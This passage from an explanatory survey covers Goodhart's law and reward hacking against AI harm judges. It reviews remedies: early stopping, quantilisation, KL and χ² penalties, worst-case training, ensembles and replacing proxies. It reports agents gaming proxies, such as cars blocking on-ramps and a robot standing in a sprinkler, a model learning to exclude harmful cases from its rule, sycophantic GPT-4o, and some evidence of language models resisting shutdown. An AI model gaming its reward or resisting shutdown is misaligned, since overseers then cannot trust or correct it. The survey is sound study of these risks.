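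The first experiment was deliberately artificial, since half of the training requests carried the maths trigger and no sensible developer would reward harmful answers. Both experiments used a single model of modest size, and each constitution went through character training only once. The experiments show that a model can keep a rule against harm in its reasoning while learning from reward to exclude cases the rule should cover. A developer could probably not rely on such a model to judge whether its own answers were harmful.

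Keeping the judge separate and never training it would protect its concept of harm from this kind of pressure. But the judge would then be a fixed target, like those in Wang's experiments, and training could push the model towards outputs that the judge gets wrong.

### Concepts that depend on who is judging

Yudkowsky also doubts that natural abstractions extend to human values. He expects an AI's concepts to resemble people's when they serve only to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects much larger differences when a concept's boundary depends on the mind using it. His example is "easy to understand". Ease depends partly on the mind doing the understanding, and an AI that has no such thing as effort might draw the boundary quite differently. He thinks human values depend on human minds in the same way.

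Harm depends partly on physical facts and partly on how people react. Any competent mind could learn enough chemistry to tell whether a recipe produces a poisonous gas. But whether a joke about a disability humiliates someone depends on what people find humiliating, and a mind that could not be humiliated could not work that out from the words alone.

Such a mind could still learn where people draw the boundary, much as an anthropologist can learn a society's taboos without sharing them. In a similar answer, Wentworth agrees that an AI would probably not use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as people do, but suggests that "easy for a human to understand" may be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans. He adds that the first uses he has in mind for a powerful AI are in science and engineering, where such concepts matter less.

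Wentworth's answer is convincing for classification, and it fits how the language model classified molecular smileys. Judge models' ratings agree less on privacy and regulated advice than on openly dangerous requests, as Yudkowsky might expect. But people also disagree about some of the harms that depend most on context, so low agreement between the models' ratings is not good evidence that their concepts are alien.

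A model's understanding of the concept is less reassuring when a system optimises against the concept. A model that predicts people's verdicts well also predicts their mistakes, as with the panel of readers described earlier. To flag an advertisement that persuades most readers that a dangerous diet is safe, the model has to predict what they would say if they knew the facts and had time to think. There are far fewer examples of such verdicts to learn from.

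### The premise still in dispute

Barnett and his critics no longer disagree much about step 1. Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, accepts that a model can answer questions such as what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He thinks the difficulty is specifying something that remains good when a very capable system optimises it, and that answering such questions as well as a human is not enough.

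Barnett considers this standard unreasonable. He points out that Yudkowsky's genie story is about judgements an ordinary person would already make, and nobody needs superhuman ethics to see what is wrong with throwing someone's mother out of a building. This is a fair reading of the story, but a search can also find outputs that fool ordinary people. The users who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before its release liked it, and a model that matched their judgement perfectly would have rated it highly too.

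One critic compares Barnett's proposal to dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answers what is good. That also takes few bits, and it would not make a superintelligence safe. Others object that a stranger would be slower and less intelligent than the system and would lack the context of its decisions, while a language model built into the system would have none of these disadvantages. The objection has some force, because larger judges resisted optimisation better in several of the experiments. But it holds only if a judge with the same abilities and information as the optimiser would catch its tricks, which the critics doubt.

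The dispute is therefore about step 2, specifically whether a judge that agrees with people about the cases they show it also agrees with them about the cases an optimiser finds. The experiments with small and medium-sized judges mostly suggest that it does not, but they do not settle the question for the strongest current models, which are much harder to steer. A direct test for harm would be to train one of those models against another acting as the judge, then ask informed people who had no part in training the judge to examine the answers it rated safest.

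## Ways of using an imperfect proxy

Even without a test for harm that stays reliable under strong optimisation, designers can limit how hard the system optimises, keep its behaviour close to what people already know, combine several tests, or replace tests as their faults appear.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising before the true result starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop. Like the hackability theorem from Skalse and colleagues, it treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function rises steadily across the solid in one direction.

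Suppose the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction differ by an angle θ of less than 90 degrees. Optimisation starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward. When it reaches a face, it must turn and follow the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may lower the true reward, and the risk grows with each turn because the path moves further from the proxy's direction.

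Let φ be the angle between the current path and the proxy's direction. A step raises the proxy by cos φ times as much as a step of the same length did at the start. In the worst case, it changes the true reward in proportion to cos(φ + θ), which is negative once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently once cos φ is less than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its initial rate.

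If θ is 30 degrees, the system should stop once a step gains less than half as much proxy reward as it did at first. On a face 45 degrees from the proxy's direction, a step gains 71 per cent as much, and the true reward rises even in the worst case. On a face at 70 degrees, a step gains only 34 per cent as much and the true reward might fall, so the system stops. But the true reward's direction might be only 40 degrees from the path, and then stopping gives up a large improvement.

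Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. This figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is a poor guide to how often human-designed proxies will fail. The rule prevented every fall, but it reduced the reward by between 10 and 44 per cent on average, depending on the environment.

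The rule also needs an upper limit on the angle θ. If the true angle exceeds that limit, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgement to estimate the angle, but it depends on the reward for every action in every state, so experts who judged only ordinary cases could badly underestimate it.

### Choosing at random from the best options

*Quantilisation* limits optimisation pressure by picking a good option at random instead of the best one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the idea, by its research fellow Jessica Taylor. Taylor was concerned about systems that maximise a utility function that leaves out something people care about, such as a system that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

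A quantiliser starts from a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of behaving, such as copying people. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top share q of the distribution, and draws from that share at random. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, as *when to use quantilization* explains. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which the designer need not know and which is never below zero. It follows that

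expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

Suppose 10,000 equally likely plans have passed a harm filter, and ten of them are harmful. All ten have a higher payoff than any harmless plan, and the payoffs of the harmless plans are normally distributed.

| Planner draws from | Chance of a harmful plan | Average payoff of the harmless plans in the draw, in standard deviations |
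|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0.1% | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 1.8 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 2.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | none left |

The chance of harm here equals the upper bound. Moving from the top 10 per cent to the top 1 per cent makes harm ten times as likely and raises the payoff of the harmless plans by about half. Taylor also proved that no other method gives a higher expected proxy score without making some action more than 1/q times as likely.

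*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The pick is probably safe even if nobody has inspected the apples. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Copying people is an obvious answer for tasks that people can already do. But if only one human plan in a million would cure a disease, the quantiliser needs a q of about one in a million, and the bound then allows expected harm up to a million times that of the trusted distribution.

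Long tasks are also a problem, because a system that draws from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence 10 billion times as likely as before. Drawing one complete plan avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution over such plans.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses quantilisation for an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks at random from the states where it observed a high reward, and stays there. If 100 states had a high observed reward and two of those had a corrupted signal, the agent ends up in a corrupted state 2 per cent of the time. A maximiser would always choose a corrupted state if it had the highest observed reward. The method is unsuitable where a single visit can do lasting harm, because the agent visits every state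 before it chooses.

### Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour

Developers of language models more often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. As Wang and colleagues describe it, training from human feedback maximises

average proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is to keep the model's answers similar to those on which people trained and checked the reward model, so the penalty mainly addresses the extremal mechanism.

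Kwa and colleagues prove that when the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero. When the error is heavy-tailed, however, a model can get a huge proxy reward with almost no divergence by occasionally giving an answer with an extreme score.

For example, suppose the probability that an answer scores above t is 1/t³, and a new model raises this probability to 10/t.

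| Threshold t | Probability of a score above t, before | After | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | one in a billion billion | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

In the second row, the average score has risen by 15, but users notice no improvement because 99.999 per cent of the answers follow almost exactly the old pattern. A stronger penalty would not remove the problem, because the model can make the divergence arbitrarily small by using rarer and more extreme answers.

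The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues still think the problem is likely to arise in several settings, such as when developers limit the divergence to a fixed amount. If a model already earns a high reward from rare exploits, the most effective way to raise its reward is then to make those exploits more extreme. The divergence can stay within the limit if the model's ordinary answers fall back towards their original quality.

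Neither of the two reward models examined seemed vulnerable in this way. The highest-scoring text found for the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Developers can also rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would ignore the largest gains and losses. Similarly, under a capped harm score, a disaster would count as no worse than a much smaller harm.

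### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under a *reference policy*, such as normal human behaviour. A proxy is *r-correlated* if this correlation is r, with r above zero, across the states and actions that the reference policy produces. Optimising the proxy is reward hacking if it yields less true reward than the reference policy does.

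One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. The two are closely related when people drive normally. But self-driving cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

This definition suits harm tests because people can estimate r by judging a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. It also allows the proxy to be completely wrong about behaviour that the reference policy never shows. The theorem that follows from it concerns the *chi-squared divergence*, written χ². This is the average, under the new policy, of how many times more likely each state and action has become, minus one. If gains are measured relative to the reference policy and in standard deviations,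 then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The bound applies to quantilisation, where drawing from the top share q gives a χ² of 1/q − 1. Suppose the proxy score is normally distributed and r is 0.9.

| Drawn from | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if errors are normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 9 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
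| Top 1% | 2.67 | 99 | −1.86 | 2.40 |

With a correlation of 0.9, drawing from the top tenth is certain to improve on the reference policy, but drawing from the top hundredth may make things worse. If the errors are normally distributed, drawing from the top hundredth is much better, so choosing the guaranteed improvement again means giving up some possible gains.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² instead of the usual KL penalty. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between a behaviour's new and old probabilities, while χ² grows with the ratio itself. For a behaviour that has become 1,000 times as likely, the KL formula gives 6.9 and the χ² formula gives 999. The χ² penalty deals with the heavy-tailed example above, where the new models have a tiny KL divergence but a χ² of about 100,000 in the first row and 100 million in the second.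 However, the guarantee requires the rewards to have finite variance, which rewards with the heaviest tails lack.

Their penalty compares how often each policy reaches each state, as well as which actions it chooses there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than normal each time, but this eventually took patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

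The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in five simulations. The pandemic proxy left out the political downsides of lockdowns, and the diabetes proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin. In the tomato simulation, a robot could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, because all the plants looked watered from there.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
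|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

The χ² penalty did better than the usual KL penalty in every column, though in the pandemic simulation a KL penalty on states did better than both (−10.24). Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by checking the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy usually cannot do. The figures therefore show what each penalty can achieve when well tuned.

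### Training against every reward that fits

A true reward with a given correlation to the proxy could take many forms. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They found a formula for the worst case, so training doesn't have to search for it. With the same units as before, the policy maximises

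r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

This expression is a tighter lower bound on the true gain. In the earlier example, it raises the guaranteed gain from 0.50 to 0.52 for the top tenth and from 0.40 to 0.46 for the top half.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. It identifies the weights under which the policy would do worst, so designers can see where their proxy is most vulnerable. This works less well when the true reward depends on a feature missing from the list.

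In the experiments, the new method usually achieved a higher worst-case reward than the χ² penalty. On the true reward, its main version did better in the pandemic and diabetes simulations and worse in the other three. The χ² penalty had an advantage in this comparison because its strength had again been chosen using the true reward, while Liu, Sun and Zheng chose r by the worst-case result.

The results depend heavily on r, the assumed correlation. In the tomato simulation, where the reference policy earned a true reward of 5.96, training with r = 0.6 gave 6.65, but r = 0.7 gave 0.16. Training with the χ² penalty gave less than 1 at every r from 0.1 to 0.9 when the theoretical formula set the penalty's strength, compared with 9.10 when the strength was tuned on the true reward. One likely reason for these poor results is that both methods estimate the divergence with a neural network, which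 can be inaccurate for behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows.

Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest estimating the correlation r from a sample with known true rewards and using the lower end of its confidence interval. If 100 judged cases gave a correlation of 0.6, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.71. A sample this small could easily include no cases of a rare but severe harm, so even 0.46 might be too high.

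### Using several proxies

An *ensemble* combines the scores of several proxies, for example by averaging them. This reduces the regressional mechanism because one judge's error can cancel another's. If k judges each have an error variance of σ², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the average has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Adding judges shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. Suppose again that true harmlessness and each judge's error follow the standard normal distribution, and that the system keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers. The table gives the average true harmlessness of the answer it keeps.

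| Judges | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 2.96 | 2.56 |
| Unlimited | 3.24 | 2.65 |

Enough judges would remove the problem if their errors were independent, but even an unlimited number would recover only about 40 per cent of the loss if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

Shared errors also matter when proxies serve as limits. Suppose a plan must pass five filters, each of which misses 1 per cent of harmful plans. If the misses were independent, only one harmful plan in 10 billion would pass all five. But if half of each filter's misses are plans that every filter misses, 0.5 per cent would pass. A planner that generates 1,000 harmful plans would then produce about five that pass.

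Judge models often share errors because they learn from similar data or from each other. Most of those that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested favoured answers with an apology, and combining them in panels did not remove the bias. Wang and colleagues warn that when developers retrain a model and its evaluator together, the two may end up with the same blind spots. In the language model experiment by Liu, Sun and Zheng, an ensemble raised the true score from 15.97 to 16.12, while their own method reached 16.32 and the χ² penalty reached 16.51.

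An ensemble of proxies can also capture a feature that one of them omits, but only if another measures it. Neth points out that a set of proxies still leaves out whatever nobody can measure.

### Changing the proxy along the way

Neth also considers whether decision theory could remove the need for a proxy. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as preferring a to c whenever it prefers a to b and b to c, it behaves as though it were maximising some utility function, even if nobody has written one down. But the axioms don't restrict which utility function this is, so an AI could satisfy all of them and still kill everyone. Teaching the AI people's preferences is no easier than building a proxy.

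A more promising idea is to replace the proxy before it does damage. Neth describes a result from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showing how this could work in their limited-budget model. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the change in true utility per unit of budget spent on it. At each stage, the proxy covers the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the system holds the rest constant. If Compactness holds, this process leads to the state with the highest true utility.

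Suppose a care home provides safety x, company y and freedom of movement z. True utility is x + y + z, the budget constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 42, and no feature can fall below zero. The home starts at (5, 3, 1), with a utility of 9.

| Stage | Safety | Company | Freedom | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Proxy covers safety and freedom | 4.09 | 3 | 4.09 | 11.17 |
| Proxy covers safety and company | 3.64 | 3.64 | 4.09 | 11.38 |
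| After many more changes | 3.81 | 3.81 | 3.81 | 11.42 |

If the designer kept the first proxy and let the system change company too, company would fall to zero. Safety and freedom would each rise to 4.36, for a total of 8.72, which is worse than at the start.

Neth objects that this method requires measuring the things that people use proxies to avoid measuring. Any feature may need to enter the proxy at some stage, so designers must be able to measure all of them. Calculating sensitivity also requires knowing how true utility changes with each feature, and the system can hardly hold a feature constant if nobody can measure it. If a care home could measure company and freedom and knew how each affected true utility, it would have little reason to start with a test that counts only falls.

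### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's proposal, which he calls "chill optimization", assumes less. Designers build the best proxy they can and let the system optimise it. If things start to get worse, they stop, try to build a better proxy, and begin again. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much. The method may never reach the best state, and even the first step may make things worse, but it avoids a long decline.

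OpenAI did something similar when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update a few days after releasing it. Users could see the change in the model's answers, and the company could restore the old version. Other harms are harder to notice. Neth points out that the effects of optimisation may be delayed. He adds that true utility can fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, or rise despite a bad proxy. A company that sees more distress among its users has to work out whether the chatbot caused it.

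The investigators in the arrhythmia trial counted deaths and had a placebo group for comparison, which is how they discovered that the drugs were killing patients. A company could check for harm in a similar way by keeping some users on an older chatbot and having people investigate harm in a sample from each group. This would be expensive, but much cheaper than judging every answer, and it would not rely on the proxy. It could still miss harm that is rare or takes years to appear.

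Stopping also has to be possible. Neth notes that governments may have legal or institutional reasons to keep pursuing a failing target. An AI system might also resist being switched off, and there is some evidence of this in language models, though it is unclear how much is role-play. Neth thinks it is probably easier to ensure that an AI lets people switch it off than to find the right proxy for every state.

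### Which remedy addresses which mechanism

Limiting how strongly a system optimises a proxy does little to stop other people from learning to manipulate it. If an advertiser discovers which words a fraud filter looks for, penalising the system that selects the advertisements will not make the filter harder to evade. Changing the filter may help, at least until advertisers learn how the new one works.

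Past results may also give little warning of manipulation. *Embedded Agency* suggests that the four mechanisms tend to appear in this order as optimisation grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Adversaries also have a reason to wait until testing is over. A remedy that worked under weak optimisation may therefore not yet have been tested against the mechanism it handles worst.

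| Remedy | Selected errors (regressional) | Unusual cases (extremal) | Omitted features | Broken causal link | Manipulation by others (adversarial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | limits the damage | works if the limit on θ is right | works if the limit on θ is right | works if the limit on θ is right | little help |
| Quantilisation | limits the damage | limits expected harm | limits expected harm | helps if the base distribution rarely breaks the link | little help |
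| KL penalty | can fail with heavy tails | helps, but can fail with heavy tails | slows the loss | helps if the reference model rarely breaks the link | little help |
| χ² penalty or worst-case training | limits the damage if r is right | limits the damage if r is right | limits the damage if r is right | helps if the reference policy rarely breaks the link | little help |
| Ensemble | removes errors that members do not share | helps where members disagree | helps if a member measures the feature | helps if some members' links survive | harder to fool every member |
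| Updating the proxy | little help | helps if people find the new errors | works if people can measure every feature | helps if a sound proxy is available | helps until others adapt |
| Stopping when things get worse | helps if people notice | helps if people notice | helps if people notice | helps if people check the outcome itself | helps if people notice |
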